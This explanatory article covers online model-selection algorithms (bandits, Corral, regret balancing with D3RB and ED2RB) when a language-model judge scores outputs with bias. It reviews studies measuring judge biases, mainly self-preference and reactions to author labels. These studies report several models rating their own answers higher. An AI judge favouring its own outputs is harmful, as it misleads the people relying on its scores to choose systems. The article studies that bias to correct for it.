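# Selecting models and judges online when the feedback is biased

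## What does it mean to select a model from a judge's scores?

Online selection means choosing among several options while already using them. A company that runs a customer-support assistant may have four language models and a dozen prompts to choose from, and it has to answer requests before it reliably knows which combination serves its customers best. An online selection algorithm tries the options on those requests, records how each one scores, and sends more requests to the options that score well. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines that look alike but pay differently. The original application was the medical trial, where finding out which drug is worse means giving it to some patients.

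Bandit algorithms come with proofs that they lose little compared with using the best option from the start, but the proofs assume that the scores are right on average. At the support company, nobody has time to read and score every answer, so a second language model scores them, and this judge can err in the same direction every time. Whether the guarantee still holds depends on the kind of error the judge makes.

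### Rounds and candidates

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook, sets out the basic model, with K candidates (called arms in the bandit literature) and T rounds. When the judge is a language model, each round starts with the algorithm picking a candidate. A request then arrives, the candidate produces an output, and the judge gives it a score between 0 and 1. The algorithm adds the score to that candidate's record and picks again. The round doesn't show how the other candidates would have done on the same request, so the algorithm has to keep trying them. The basic model also assumes that each candidate's scores are drawn independently from an unknown distribution that doesn't change over time.

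Almost anything that produces an output for the judge to score can be a candidate. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) selects among service configurations, which can differ in the underlying model, the prompt template, the reasoning-depth setting or the available tools, and also in things unrelated to language models, such as the staffing rule. In *No One Size Fits All* (2026), the candidates are ways of rewriting a user's query before a model answers it, and the reward combines a language-model judge's verdict with two measures of textual overlap.

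A candidate can also be a learning algorithm. *Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees* (Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile, 2024) studies a meta-learner that chooses which algorithm to follow in each round from a pool of base learners. Only the chosen base learner receives the round's result, so a base learner improves only when it is chosen, and a poor early record may reflect little more than a lack of training. Regret balancing, a family of methods that keeps the base learners' estimated losses level, is designed for this case.

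### Regret and best-arm identification

Write μ(a) for the true score of candidate a, meaning its average quality over the requests that come in, as a careful human reviewer would rate it. Let μ(best) be the highest true score in the pool. If the algorithm picks candidates a₁, a₂, and so on up to a_T, its regret after T rounds is

R(T) = T × μ(best) − (μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)).

Each round spent on a candidate with a true score of 0.5, when the best has 0.7, adds 0.2 to the regret. Regret is calculated from true scores, whatever feedback the algorithm sees. *Beyond Static Bias* (Lu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit in a bandit with two sources of feedback. One is cheap and biased (a language-model judge, in one experiment), and the other is expensive and accurate. The algorithm may query either, but regret depends only on the accurate source's averages, weighted by the cost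 of each query.

A good algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than T. Suppose a proof caps it at √T, leaving aside the constants and logarithms that real bounds carry. After 100 rounds the total loss is at most 10, or 0.1 per round. After 10,000 rounds it is at most 100, or 0.01 per round, and after a million rounds the loss per round is down to 0.001. The total goes on rising while the average goes to zero, since √T divided by T is 1/√T. Compare an algorithm that forever sends one request in ten to a candidate 0.2 worse than the best. Its regret is 0.02 × T, its average loss is 0.02 per round, and no amount of further data brings that down. (All of this is relative to the pool. If every candidate answers badly, an algorithm with vanishing average regret answers badly too.)

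Sometimes the losses along the way hardly matter and the company only wants to know which candidate to install, a problem called best-arm identification. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence in Restless Bandits* (2023) distinguishes a fixed-budget version, which minimizes the chance of error in a given number of rounds, from a fixed-confidence version, which reaches a given accuracy as early as possible. Ao and colleagues use the fixed-confidence version, in which the algorithm may stop at any time provided that it names the best candidate with probability at least 1 − δ, or 95% when δ is 0.05.

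Minimizing regret and identifying the best candidate conflict to some degree, because an algorithm with very low regret rarely tries the losing candidates and so collects little evidence that they are losing. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) shows that the expected shortfall of the candidate the algorithm finally recommends is at least exp(−C × R), where R is the cumulative regret and C a constant. If regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, the shortfall can shrink no faster than polynomially, whereas a procedure built for identification can make it shrink exponentially. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, however, treats good regret algorithms as essentially good at identification too, with room for improvement in some regimes. Regret is the natural measure for a service with live users, and identification for an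 offline comparison before a launch.

Either way, the algorithm has to divide its rounds between using the candidate that looks best (exploitation) and testing the others (exploration). An upper-confidence-bound rule, an idea that *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) traces to Lai and Robbins in 1985, adds a margin for uncertainty to each candidate's average score so far and picks the candidate with the highest sum. In the textbook version, the margin is √(2 log T / n), where n is the number of times the algorithm has tried the candidate. With T = 10,000, a candidate with an average of 0.70 over 2,500 trials gets a margin of about 0.09 and a sum of 0.79. One with an average of 0.60 over 100 trials gets a margin of about 0.43 and a sum of 1.03, so the algorithm tries it next. If it really is worse, further trials shrink its margin until its sum drops below the leader's,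 and the algorithm rarely tries it after that. The margin accounts for only one kind of error, the difference between the average of n scores and the value that average would approach with unlimited trials.

### A language model as judge

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the practice its usual name and described the forms it still takes. In single-answer grading, the judge reads a question and one answer and returns a score. In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers and decides which is better or declares a tie. A reference solution in the prompt can help where one exists, as in mathematics. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human reviewers on over 80% of verdicts, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. GPT-4 is long out of date, but *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) still lists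 pairwise preference and numerical scoring as the common forms, used to reduce reliance on costly human annotation.

Human review costs much more than a judge's scores, and it is too slow for a selection algorithm that needs a score in every round for thousands of rounds. Ao and colleagues observe that a call-centre supervisor may manage to review a few dozen calls a day out of thousands, and they use illustrative costs of $0.01 for a judge's score and $0.20 for a human review. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a benchmark for judges with 650 questions and six answers to each, and estimates that having human experts repeat its consistency checks would cost roughly $82,000 and take roughly 100 days.

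Grading answers one at a time estimates a model's own accuracy or quality, while a pairwise verdict estimates its win rate against a particular opponent (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). Single scores fit directly into the round described above. Pairwise feedback needs a dueling bandit, in which the algorithm picks two candidates per round and learns only which of them did better. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly with the number of candidates, and ten candidates already make 45 pairs.

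The advantage of pairwise verdicts is that they can separate answers that would tie on single scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested both methods with one judge, a GPT-5 snapshot from August 2025, on the same 7,000 pairs of answers. When the judge scored each answer from 0 to 100, it tied 59.8% of the pairs because it used only about 20 distinct values. When asked directly which answer was better, it tied 3.9%. Selection by single scores achieved 21.1% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random pick, while selection by pairwise verdicts achieved 61.2%. These percentages somewhat overstate the judge's ability, since 500 of the pairs contained a deliberately unhelpful answer, and pairwise verdicts did not keep their advantage in every stricter test with four answers per question.

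### True score, bias and noise

A judge's score for one output splits into three parts:

judge score = true score + bias + noise.

Noise is the part of a judge's error that averages to zero over repeated scoring. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports an experiment in which two judges scored the same responses 50 times. The judges' own variation on identical input made up 44.7% of the total variance in single scores, so a single 8 against a single 9 does not show that one response is better. Averaging more scores reduces the noise, and the upper-confidence-bound margin allows for it until enough scores have been collected.

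Bias is the average difference that remains after noise averages out. Ao and colleagues let it depend on both the candidate and the item, so a judge might overrate long answers from one assistant only on billing questions. Averaged over the incoming items, each candidate k has a bias b(k), and the average of its judge scores converges to μ(k) + b(k). Schultzberg (2026) notes in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that if a judge treats two versions of a product differently, more tasks only make the biased estimate more precise. The bandit proofs exclude bias by assumption. Pacchiano and colleagues assume that the expected observed reward equals the true mean reward, which allows for noise but not bias.

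A common bias, however, does not affect the selection. If the judge adds 0.05 to every candidate's score, the order and the gaps between candidates stay the same, though the winner's score is no longer an accurate measure of how good it is. Candidate-dependent bias changes the gaps and can reverse the order.

Common and candidate-dependent bias are hard to separate cleanly, because a judge that only marks answers right or wrong can apply the same error rates to every candidate and still bias their scores by different amounts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses an example in which the judge passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. A model with a true accuracy of 0.20 then gets an expected score of 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.42, and a model with a true accuracy of 0.90 gets 0.84. The weak model gains 0.22 and the strong one loses 0.06, but their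 order is safe because, with these error rates, every true gap shrinks to 60% of its size and keeps its sign. Schultzberg notes more generally that a judge equally accurate on both versions only rescales the difference between them, while accuracy that depends on the version can reverse it. The damage therefore comes from judges that treat equally good outputs differently according to who produced them or how they look, as with self-preference (rating its own outputs too high) or verbosity bias (rating longer answers too high).

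A judge's scores can correlate well with human ratings and still be poor at picking a winner. On 5,000 prompts with four answers each, Landesberg found a correlation of 0.47 between the judge's scores and the reference scores, which many teams would accept. Most of that correlation came from agreement about which prompts drew good answers overall. The correlation among answers to the same prompt, the only part that helps to pick a winner, was 0.27.

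The "true score" is whatever the company has decided to maximise, usually a careful reviewer's verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports that human reviewers are far from perfectly consistent. A better verdict also doesn't guarantee a better result with users, and Schultzberg examines the link between the two.

The calculations use an invented example in which a company chooses between two support assistants, A and B. The judge scores A correctly on average and overrates B by 0.08.

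| | True score | Bias | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Assistant B | 0.66 | +0.08 | 0.74 |

### Choosing a model and choosing a judge

The company in this example uses a fixed judge to choose an assistant. It could also ask which judge to use, since that choice may determine which assistant wins. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, and the same five models then acted as judges. Three different models ranked first, depending on the judge.

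Choosing the judge can itself be a bandit problem, in which the judges are the candidates and each round outputs a verdict. A judge's true score is then how well its verdicts match those of a careful reviewer, so estimating it requires a reference. Human labels can serve as the reference, but people must be paid to produce them. Zhu and colleagues instead use the average of their five judges. This reveals a judge that is stricter or more lenient than the rest, but not a bias that all five share, because the average has the same bias.

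## How do online selection algorithms guarantee low regret?

When the candidates are fixed options, such as a dozen finished prompts, the guarantee comes from the upper-confidence-bound margin. Every candidate's average very likely lies within its margin of the true score. If so, the best candidate's sum (average plus margin) is never below its true score, and any other candidate's sum is at most its true score plus twice its margin. A candidate that is 0.2 worse than the best therefore gets no more rounds once its margin falls below 0.1. With 10,000 rounds and the textbook margin, this happens after at most about 1,840 trials, which add about 370 to the regret. With a million rounds, the limit rises only to about 2,760 trials.

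This reasoning holds only if a candidate's true score stays the same however often the algorithm tries it. But in a pool of base learners, the scores change as the learners learn.

### A learner improves only when it is played

Suppose the support company has two base learners that choose among the same dozen prompts. The first explores widely and scores badly for 1,000 rounds before settling on the best prompt. The second settles on a middling prompt almost at once. A meta-learner that treats them as fixed options stops following the first learner's choices because of its low early scores, so that learner never finishes exploring.

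Agarwal, Luo and colleagues (2016) describe this trap in *Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* and change the goal in response. An ordinary bandit guarantee compares the meta-learner with the learners' actual performance during the run. Agarwal and colleagues instead aim to compare it with how the best learner would have performed alone, playing every round and receiving every score.

No meta-learner can achieve this for arbitrary learners. Agarwal and colleagues construct two learners, one of which has constant regret on its own, for which any meta-learner combining them has regret proportional to T. The construction relies on learners whose behaviour changes completely under a meta-learner. To exclude such cases, Agarwal and colleagues require stability, which limits how fast a learner's regret may grow when its feedback is rare and rescaled. The rescaling makes up for the rounds in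 which a learner isn't picked. If the meta-learner picks a learner with probability 0.01, it multiplies the observed loss by 100 when it picks that learner and reports a loss of zero in all other rounds. The reported losses are right on average, but they vary more as the probability shrinks.

A good meta-learner therefore has to keep the probabilities from getting too small. EXP3, a standard randomized bandit algorithm, lets them fall exponentially as a candidate's losses add up. Suppose there are two learners, and the gap between their total losses, multiplied by the learning rate (the step size of the update), is 10. EXP3 plays the worse learner about once in 22,000 rounds. Corral, the meta-learner that Agarwal and colleagues propose, lets the inverse of the probability grow only linearly with the losses, so its basic update would still play that learner about once in 11 rounds. Corral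 also raises the learning rate of a learner whose probability has dropped, so it responds quickly if that learner later improves. Adding forced random exploration to EXP3 is a cruder remedy. It raises the regret over T rounds to the order of T^(2/3) even if every learner achieves √T, which after a million rounds means 10,000 instead of 1,000.

Corral's weakness is that its learning rate has to be set from the regret of the learner it should compete with, which the company rarely knows. *Model Selection in Contextual Stochastic Bandit Problems* (Pacchiano, Rao and colleagues, 2020) makes Corral easier to use by adding a wrapper that passes the original scores to the learners, so that almost any bandit algorithm can join the pool. The paper also shows that if the best learner's regret is c√T, Corral achieves the same regret up to logarithmic factors when c is known, but the bound becomes c²√T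 when c is unknown.

### Regret balancing

Regret balancing instead keeps the learners' estimated losses roughly equal. If M learners have each lost about as much as the best one, the total loss is about M times the best learner's. A bad learner reaches the common level after a few plays, and the algorithm then doesn't play it again until the others reach that level too.

*Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees*, the 2024 paper by Pacchiano and colleagues, measures a learner's performance by its regret coefficient. After k plays, this is

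d(k) = max{ regret over the learner's first k plays / √k, d_min },

where d_min is a small positive constant, 1 by default. A learner that has lost 60 after 900 plays has a coefficient of 60/30 = 2. If its regret keeps growing like √k, the coefficient stays at 2. A learner stuck on a prompt 0.2 worse than the best loses 0.2 per play, so its coefficient is 2 after 100 plays and 20 after 10,000.

The meta-learner can't calculate a learner's coefficient during the run because the coefficient depends on the best policy's true score, which is unknown. So it keeps an estimate d̂ for each learner and multiplies that estimate by √n, where n is the number of times it has played the learner. The product, d̂√n, is the learner's balancing potential, an estimate of the total regret the learner has caused so far.

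All potentials start at d_min. In each round the meta-learner picks the learner with the smallest potential, passes it the request, plays the policy it suggests and receives a score. It then updates only that learner's play count, score total, coefficient estimate and potential.

With accurate estimates, this rule divides the rounds in inverse proportion to the squared coefficients. If two learners have coefficients 1 and 3, the better one gets 9,000 of 10,000 rounds and the worse one gets 1,000, because this split gives each a regret of about 95 (1 × √9,000 and 3 × √1,000). The total regret is about 190, compared with 100 if the company had used only the better learner.

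Earlier regret-balancing methods needed a candidate regret bound for each learner in advance, and they permanently dropped any learner whose scores fell short of its bound. These bounds usually come from theory and are far too loose. They also describe a learner's average behaviour over many possible runs, while individual runs can differ a great deal. For example, a learner that explores too little may find the best option early and do very well, or it may get stuck on a poor one. Pacchiano and colleagues estimate the coefficient for the current run, so the meta-learner can take advantage of a lucky one.

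### Doubling the coefficient or estimating it

Pacchiano and colleagues propose two algorithms that differ in how they update d̂. D3RB (Doubling Data-Driven Regret Balancing) starts every estimate at d_min and doubles it when the scores show that it is too low. After each play of learner i, it checks whether

average(i) + d̂(i)/√n(i) + margin(i) < the highest value of average(j) − margin(j) in the pool.

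Pacchiano and colleagues use what they call a misspecification test to check whether a learner's regret coefficient is too small. The test adds the learner's average score, the average regret that its current coefficient allows, and a margin for noise. The margin is c√(ln(M ln n / δ) / n), where c is a constant and δ is the permitted probability of failure. If the coefficient is large enough, the sum is at least as high as the true score of the best policy. If another learner's cautious estimate exceeds the sum, the coefficient must be too small.

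Suppose one learner steadily averages 0.60 and another 0.70, with d_min = 1, c = 1 and δ = 0.05. Both coefficients start at 1, so the learners take turns. After about 3,400 plays each, the weaker learner fails the test, with 0.658 on the left side and 0.659 on the right. D3RB doubles its coefficient to 2, which raises its potential from about 58 to 117. The stronger learner then gets about 10,200 rounds in a row before its own potential reaches 117. On its next play the weaker learner fails again and its coefficient rises to 4, so it has to wait until the stronger learner has had about 54,000 plays in total. It stays in the pool and can come back if the stronger learner's scores deteriorate.

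The doubling stops once the estimate is at least as large as the true coefficient, because the left side of the test is then no lower than the best policy's true score, which no other learner's cautious estimate can exceed. The estimate is therefore never more than twice the highest value that the true coefficient has reached.

ED2RB (Estimating Data-Driven Regret Balancing) calculates the coefficient directly, without the test. It subtracts the learner's own average plus margin from the best cautious average in the pool, multiplies the difference by √n, and uses d_min if the result is lower. In the example, its estimate for the weaker learner is also about 1 after 3,400 plays, but then climbs gradually instead of jumping to 2. The estimate can also fall when a learner improves. To keep the selection stable, ED2RB never lets a potential decrease or more than double in one step.

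### The two theorems

For D3RB, Pacchiano and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every number of rounds T,

R(T) = Õ( d × M√T + d² × √(MT) ),

where Õ means that the bound leaves out constants and logarithms. The d here belongs to the best learner. For each learner, take the highest value its coefficient reaches during the run, and d is the smallest of these values. The theorem for ED2RB has the same form, but replaces the highest value with the coefficient at certain late points in the run. This d is never larger than D3RB's, and it can be much smaller if the best learner starts badly and then improves.

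The factor √T means that the average loss per round goes to zero. Pacchiano, Rao and colleagues showed in 2020 that no meta-learner can in general do better than √T, even if one learner in the pool has regret that grows only as log T.

The regret bound depends on M, the number of learners, because balancing lets every learner lose about as much as the best one. Doubling M doubles the bound's first term and multiplies the second by about 1.4.

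The factor d² arises because the best learner may get too few plays. Suppose its coefficient is 5 and a rival's estimated coefficient is at the minimum of 1. Their potentials are equal when the rival has had 25 times as many plays, say 10,000 against 400. After 400 plays, the best learner has lost an average of 5/√400 = 0.25 per round. The rival passes the test if its average loss is about the same, so it may lose 0.25 × 10,000 = 2,500 in total. Had the best learner played all 10,400 rounds, it would have lost only about 510. The meta-learner can't detect this because a learner's first 400 plays don't show how good it would be after 10,000.

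With two learners, d = 5 and 10,000 rounds, the terms of the bound are 1,000 and about 3,540, against 500 for the best learner alone. The proof for D3RB multiplies each term by 6, which brings the bound to about 27,000. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so regret cannot exceed 10,000 over 10,000 rounds, and the bound guarantees nothing at this point. After a million rounds, it guarantees an average regret of at most about 0.27 per round, leaving aside some smaller terms. The theorem shows how regret grows, but it is a poor forecast of how much a particular company will lose.

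### Why d² is hard to avoid

A sharper analysis would not remove the square in general. Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, proved a lower bound for a meta-learner that has to do well against both a small set of policies and a larger set containing it. Write N for the number of policies in the larger set. An algorithm that knew it needed the larger set could achieve regret of about √(T ln N), which corresponds to d = √(ln N). Marinov and Zimmert show that if the regret against the small set is at most C√T in every environment, there is an environment in which the regret against the larger set is at least of the order of

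max{ C, (ln N)/C } × √T.

For example, if ln N is 100, then d is 10. With C = 1, the algorithm does very well whenever the small set is enough, but its worst-case regret against the larger set is of order 100√T, or d²√T. With C = 10, the regret against the larger set falls to order 10√T, but the guarantee for the small set is also no better than 10√T. No setting gives both √T on the small set and 10√T on the large one.

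The proof uses a safe option with a known score of ½ + Δ/4 and a large number of risky policies. Either all the risky policies score ½ on average, or one of them scores ½ + Δ/2. The algorithm learns only by playing a risky option, and if no good policy exists, each such play adds Δ/4 to its expected regret. Marinov and Zimmert show that detecting whether a good policy exists takes about as many plays as identifying it, on the order of (ln N)/Δ². An algorithm that must have low regret against the safe option can't make that many risky plays.

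This proof covers algorithms that choose a policy before looking at the request. Marinov and Zimmert prove a similar trade-off for all algorithms, but only in an environment that reacts to the algorithm's earlier choices. Both are worst-case results. A company that knows roughly what d is can do better by setting d_min to that value, which makes D3RB's bound grow linearly with d.

### Experiments on synthetic bandits

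Pacchiano and colleagues tested the algorithms on simulated problems, repeating each one 100 times. In the "self" task, all base learners are copies of the same algorithm. In "conf" they differ in how much they explore, and in "dim" they differ in how many features of each option they consider. The comparison included Corral, EXP3, a regret-balancing grid (several copies of each learner with different candidate bounds), an upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB) and Greedy, which always follows the learner with the best average so far. The figures are average cumulative regret, so lower is better.

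| Task | D3RB | ED2RB | Corral | Grid | UCB | Greedy | EXP3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-armed bandit, self | 431 | 560 | 5,498 | 6,452 | 574 | 6,404 | 5,892 |
| Five-armed bandit, conf | 1,608 | 1,413 | 2,807 | 3,452 | 918 | 2,505 | 3,007 |
| Linear bandit, conf | 1,150 | 1,135 | 2,605 | 3,169 | 3,052 | 2,553 | 2,491 |
| Contextual linear bandit, conf | 411 | 406 | 1,632 | 1,073 | 1,644 | 991 | 1,086 |
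| Linear bandit, dim | 1,733 | 1,556 | 3,166 | 4,223 | 3,932 | 3,385 | 3,315 |
| Contextual linear bandit, dim | 2,347 | 2,365 | 5,294 | 6,258 | 5,718 | 4,778 | 5,742 |

The differences are largest on the self task. Since all the copies are equally good on average, a meta-learner can gain only by finding the copies that happen to be performing well. D3RB's regret was 431, less than a tenth of Corral's 5,498. Its lead over UCB is less certain, because their two-standard-error ranges overlap (±182 for D3RB and ±34 for UCB).

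UCB clearly had the lowest regret on the conf task with the five-armed bandit, at 918 against 1,413 for ED2RB. It has no guarantee of low regret when the candidates are learners, and on the linear conf task its regret was more than twice that of either balancing algorithm. A company with simple learners might still do well with UCB.

The appendix adds twelve more experiments, for a total of eighteen. Either D3RB or ED2RB had the lowest average regret in fifteen of them when Corral used its default learning rate. With a rate ten times higher, Corral had a regret of 319 on a conf task where D3RB had 811, and 4,369 on another where ED2RB had 8,237, but it was still well behind on most of the other tasks. Part of the advantage of D3RB and ED2RB is that they worked well with one setting throughout, which matters to a company that can't rerun its customers' requests to tune a learning rate. All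 the rewards came from simulators with known averages, so the experiments don't test how a judge's errors would affect the algorithms.

### Reinforcement learning and Bayesian selection

*Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (Afshar and Pacchiano, 2025) uses D3RB to choose which reinforcement-learning agent to train in each round. These agents learn by trial and error in games or simulated control tasks. Each round is one episode, and the base learners are agents with different settings. On four Atari games, D3RB chose among three network architectures and gave the most training to the one that did best alone. The best architecture got 58% of the rounds in Pong but only 41% in Ms Pac-Man, where the runner-up got 40%.

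Afshar and Pacchiano also had six meta-learners choose among five learning rates on simulated control tasks. UCB led at first, but its performance levelled off because it kept choosing a learning rate that had been best early in training. D3RB and ED2RB switched to other rates and finished ahead. Each curve averages only three runs, so the results illustrate the starvation problem but don't measure it precisely.

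Running several copies of the same agent can also protect against a failed run. Afshar and Pacchiano prove that D3RB achieves its usual regret bound as long as one copy succeeds. If each copy fails independently with probability 0.3, three copies all fail with probability 0.027. The bound still grows with the number of copies, which they name as an obstacle to using the method with large pools.

*Bayesian Online Model Selection* (Afshar, Zhang and Pacchiano, 2026) starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the environments the meta-learner might face. In each round, the algorithm draws one plausible set of average rewards from the updated distribution. It then calculates how much each learner's past actions would have lost if those averages were true, and plays the learner with the smallest loss. All the learners' scores update the same distribution, so each learner's data help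 to evaluate the others.

The resulting bound is Õ(d × M√T + √(MT)), with no d². It limits the average regret over environments drawn from the prior, so it doesn't contradict Marinov and Zimmert's result, which concerns the worst environment. Afshar and colleagues say that the two kinds of bound are not directly comparable. Their theorem also requires the prior to be correct. In simulations with a wrong prior, the meta-learner recovered if at least one base learner had the correct prior, but was not competitive otherwise.

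### Where the proof needs unbiased scores

The proofs for D3RB and ED2RB both begin by comparing two sums for each learner, the scores it has received and the true scores of the policies it played. With high probability, the two never differ by more than

c√(n ln(M ln n / δ)),

for any learner, in any round. Dividing by n gives the margin in the misspecification test.

To prove this, Pacchiano and colleagues write the difference between the sums as a series of terms, one per play, each equal to the observed score minus the policy's true score. They then replace the true score with the expected observed score, which assumes that scores are right on average. Under that assumption, each term has an expected value of zero, whatever happened in earlier rounds, and the sum of n such terms typically grows only like √n. If a judge overrates a learner's outputs by b, each term averages b instead,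 and the sum drifts by b × n. The judge overrates assistant B by 0.08, so with the settings of the doubling example, the drift exceeds the permitted difference after about 875 plays.

The later steps all rely on this one. The argument that D3RB stops doubling soon enough uses it twice to replace observed averages with true averages, once for the learner and once for its rivals. Corral has no such step because Agarwal and colleagues assume, in their definition of a round, that the loss the algorithm observes is the loss it incurs.

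## Which systematic errors do language-model judges make?

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described three biases that can affect some candidates more than others and so change which one wins. A judge may favour its own answers (self-preference), longer answers (verbosity bias) or answers in a particular place in the prompt (position bias). Later work also describes sensitivity to labels that name an answer's author. Estimates of all four biases vary widely, partly because researchers measure them in different ways.

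### Self-preference or better answers?

Suppose that assistant B runs on the same model as the judge, and that the judge gives B an average score of 0.74 and assistant A an average of 0.70. The difference doesn't show self-preference, since B's answers might be better. A score for B that is 0.08 higher than a human reviewer's doesn't show it either, since the judge may score every other assistant higher by the same amount.

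Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, make both comparisons at once with a regression. In simplified form, it is

judge score = δ + β × human score + γ × own + error,

where "own" is 1 if the judge's model wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. The judge's general leniency goes into δ, and β measures how closely its scores follow the human ones. What remains is γ, the extra score that the judge gives its own answer over another model's answer with the same human score. With β = 0.8, γ = 0.25 and δ = 0, a judge gives 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to another model's if people rate both at 0.5. Since δ and a positive β affect all candidates alike, only γ can change their order.

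Nine models answered 596 prompts and then judged all the answers, and three trained annotators rated each answer on qualities such as helpfulness and completeness. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated itself. The effects were around 0.02, about as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0.

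Separating self-bias from real differences in quality depends on the human scores. If the judge scores long answers higher than people do, and also writes long answers, the self-bias term γ includes some of that verbosity bias, though adding a control for length hardly changed the estimates. The human ratings were also noisy. All three annotators agreed 81% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.28. Where the ratings don't reflect a real difference in quality, the regression can attribute that difference to self-bias.

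### Replacing the judge's own wrong answer

Difficult questions can also make self-preference look stronger than it is. A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which of two answers is right. If it votes at random, it picks its own wrong answer half the time, and a researcher who counts those votes will report strong self-preference, even though the judge might have picked another model's wrong answer just as often.

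Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, test for self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own answers. They take questions on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference model's, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer. Then they replace that answer with one from a third model that also lost to the reference on the same question, and record the probability again. They count only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference. For example, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62.0%. The difference was 19.3 points, which implies an average probability of about 42.7% for other models' wrong answers.

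Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 comparisons. On average, evaluator uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. In 44% of the experiments the corrected figure was zero or negative, and about half lost statistical significance. On one dataset, GPT-4 voted for its own inferior news summaries 49.2% of the time and for other models' inferior summaries 17.8 points more often, so the first figure alone is not evidence of self-preference.

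The remaining 10% is spread very unevenly. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the average reduction was 98.8%, but a judge whose corrected figure is negative counts as a reduction of more than 100%, which offsets smaller reductions by other judges. Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 20.0 points there, though on only 20 questions. Llama 3.3 70B kept an excess of 23.3 points on MMLU, and Gemma 2 9B kept 22.9 on open-ended instructions. Larger models tended to keep more of their self-preference than smaller ones.

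Two answers can both lose to the reference even if one is much worse than the other. To check whether this affected their results, Roytburg and colleagues restricted the comparison to models of similar ability, and separately to answers with the same mistake. The results were consistent, with larger margins of error. The control is weaker for open-ended tasks, where other language models decided which answer was worse. Also, most of the judges date from 2024 or earlier.

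The correction shows how much a judge favours answers because they are its own. When a company is choosing between assistants A and B, the judge's uncertainty alone can also favour one of them. Judges tend to evaluate a task better when they can do it themselves. If B runs on the judge's model, B's wrong answers are mostly to questions that the judge can't solve either, while some of A's are to questions that it can, so the judge tends to miss a larger share of B's errors.

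Suppose the judge passes every right answer, half of the wrong answers to questions it can't solve, and a tenth of the wrong answers to questions it can. If A's wrong answers are split equally between the two kinds of question, 30% of them pass, and A averages 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.79. All of B's wrong answers are to questions the judge can't solve, so B averages 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.50 = 0.83 and wins. But this judge is equally likely to pass any two wrong answers to the same question, so the control would show no self-preference.

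### Self-preference in current judges

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other seven did on average, even the models whose answers ranked among the weakest. The average difference was 1.22 places. In simulated consultations with patients, it was 0.53 to 0.62 places.

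Every judge ranks the same answer, so a model doesn't look biased just because it writes good answers. But the measure uses no human ranking, so it doesn't show whether the model judging its own answer or the other seven judges are closer to the truth. It also doesn't separate a model's preference for its own answers from mistakes it makes both when writing and when judging. For example, a model that has a drug's dose wrong will write the wrong dose and then accept it when judging. In a selection, both the preference and the mistakes would help the candidate that runs on the judge's model.

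*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different result by having models judge selections instead of written text. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 and repeated this 30 times. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections among the best. After controlling for selection quality and judge severity, and excluding two judges whose scores barely varied, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

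Errors can average to zero when judges err in opposite directions. When Chae and colleagues let the effect differ by judge, the standard deviation between judges was 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on the quality scored. That spread matters more than the average to a company that relies on one judge. The experiment also can't rule out a preference for familiar wording, because the selections contain none of the judge's own wording. The doctors' questions produced full written answers, so the two results are compatible, and those answers are closer to what a support company would give its judge.

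A related error is to favour other models from the judge's own family, which *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines.

### Author labels

Chae and colleagues also tested how telling a judge who made a selection affects its score. For each judge, they paired 40 of its own selections with 40 from other models that it had scored almost the same without labels. They presented every selection both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model". Judges scored selections 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale when the label said the selection was their own, whoever had really made it.

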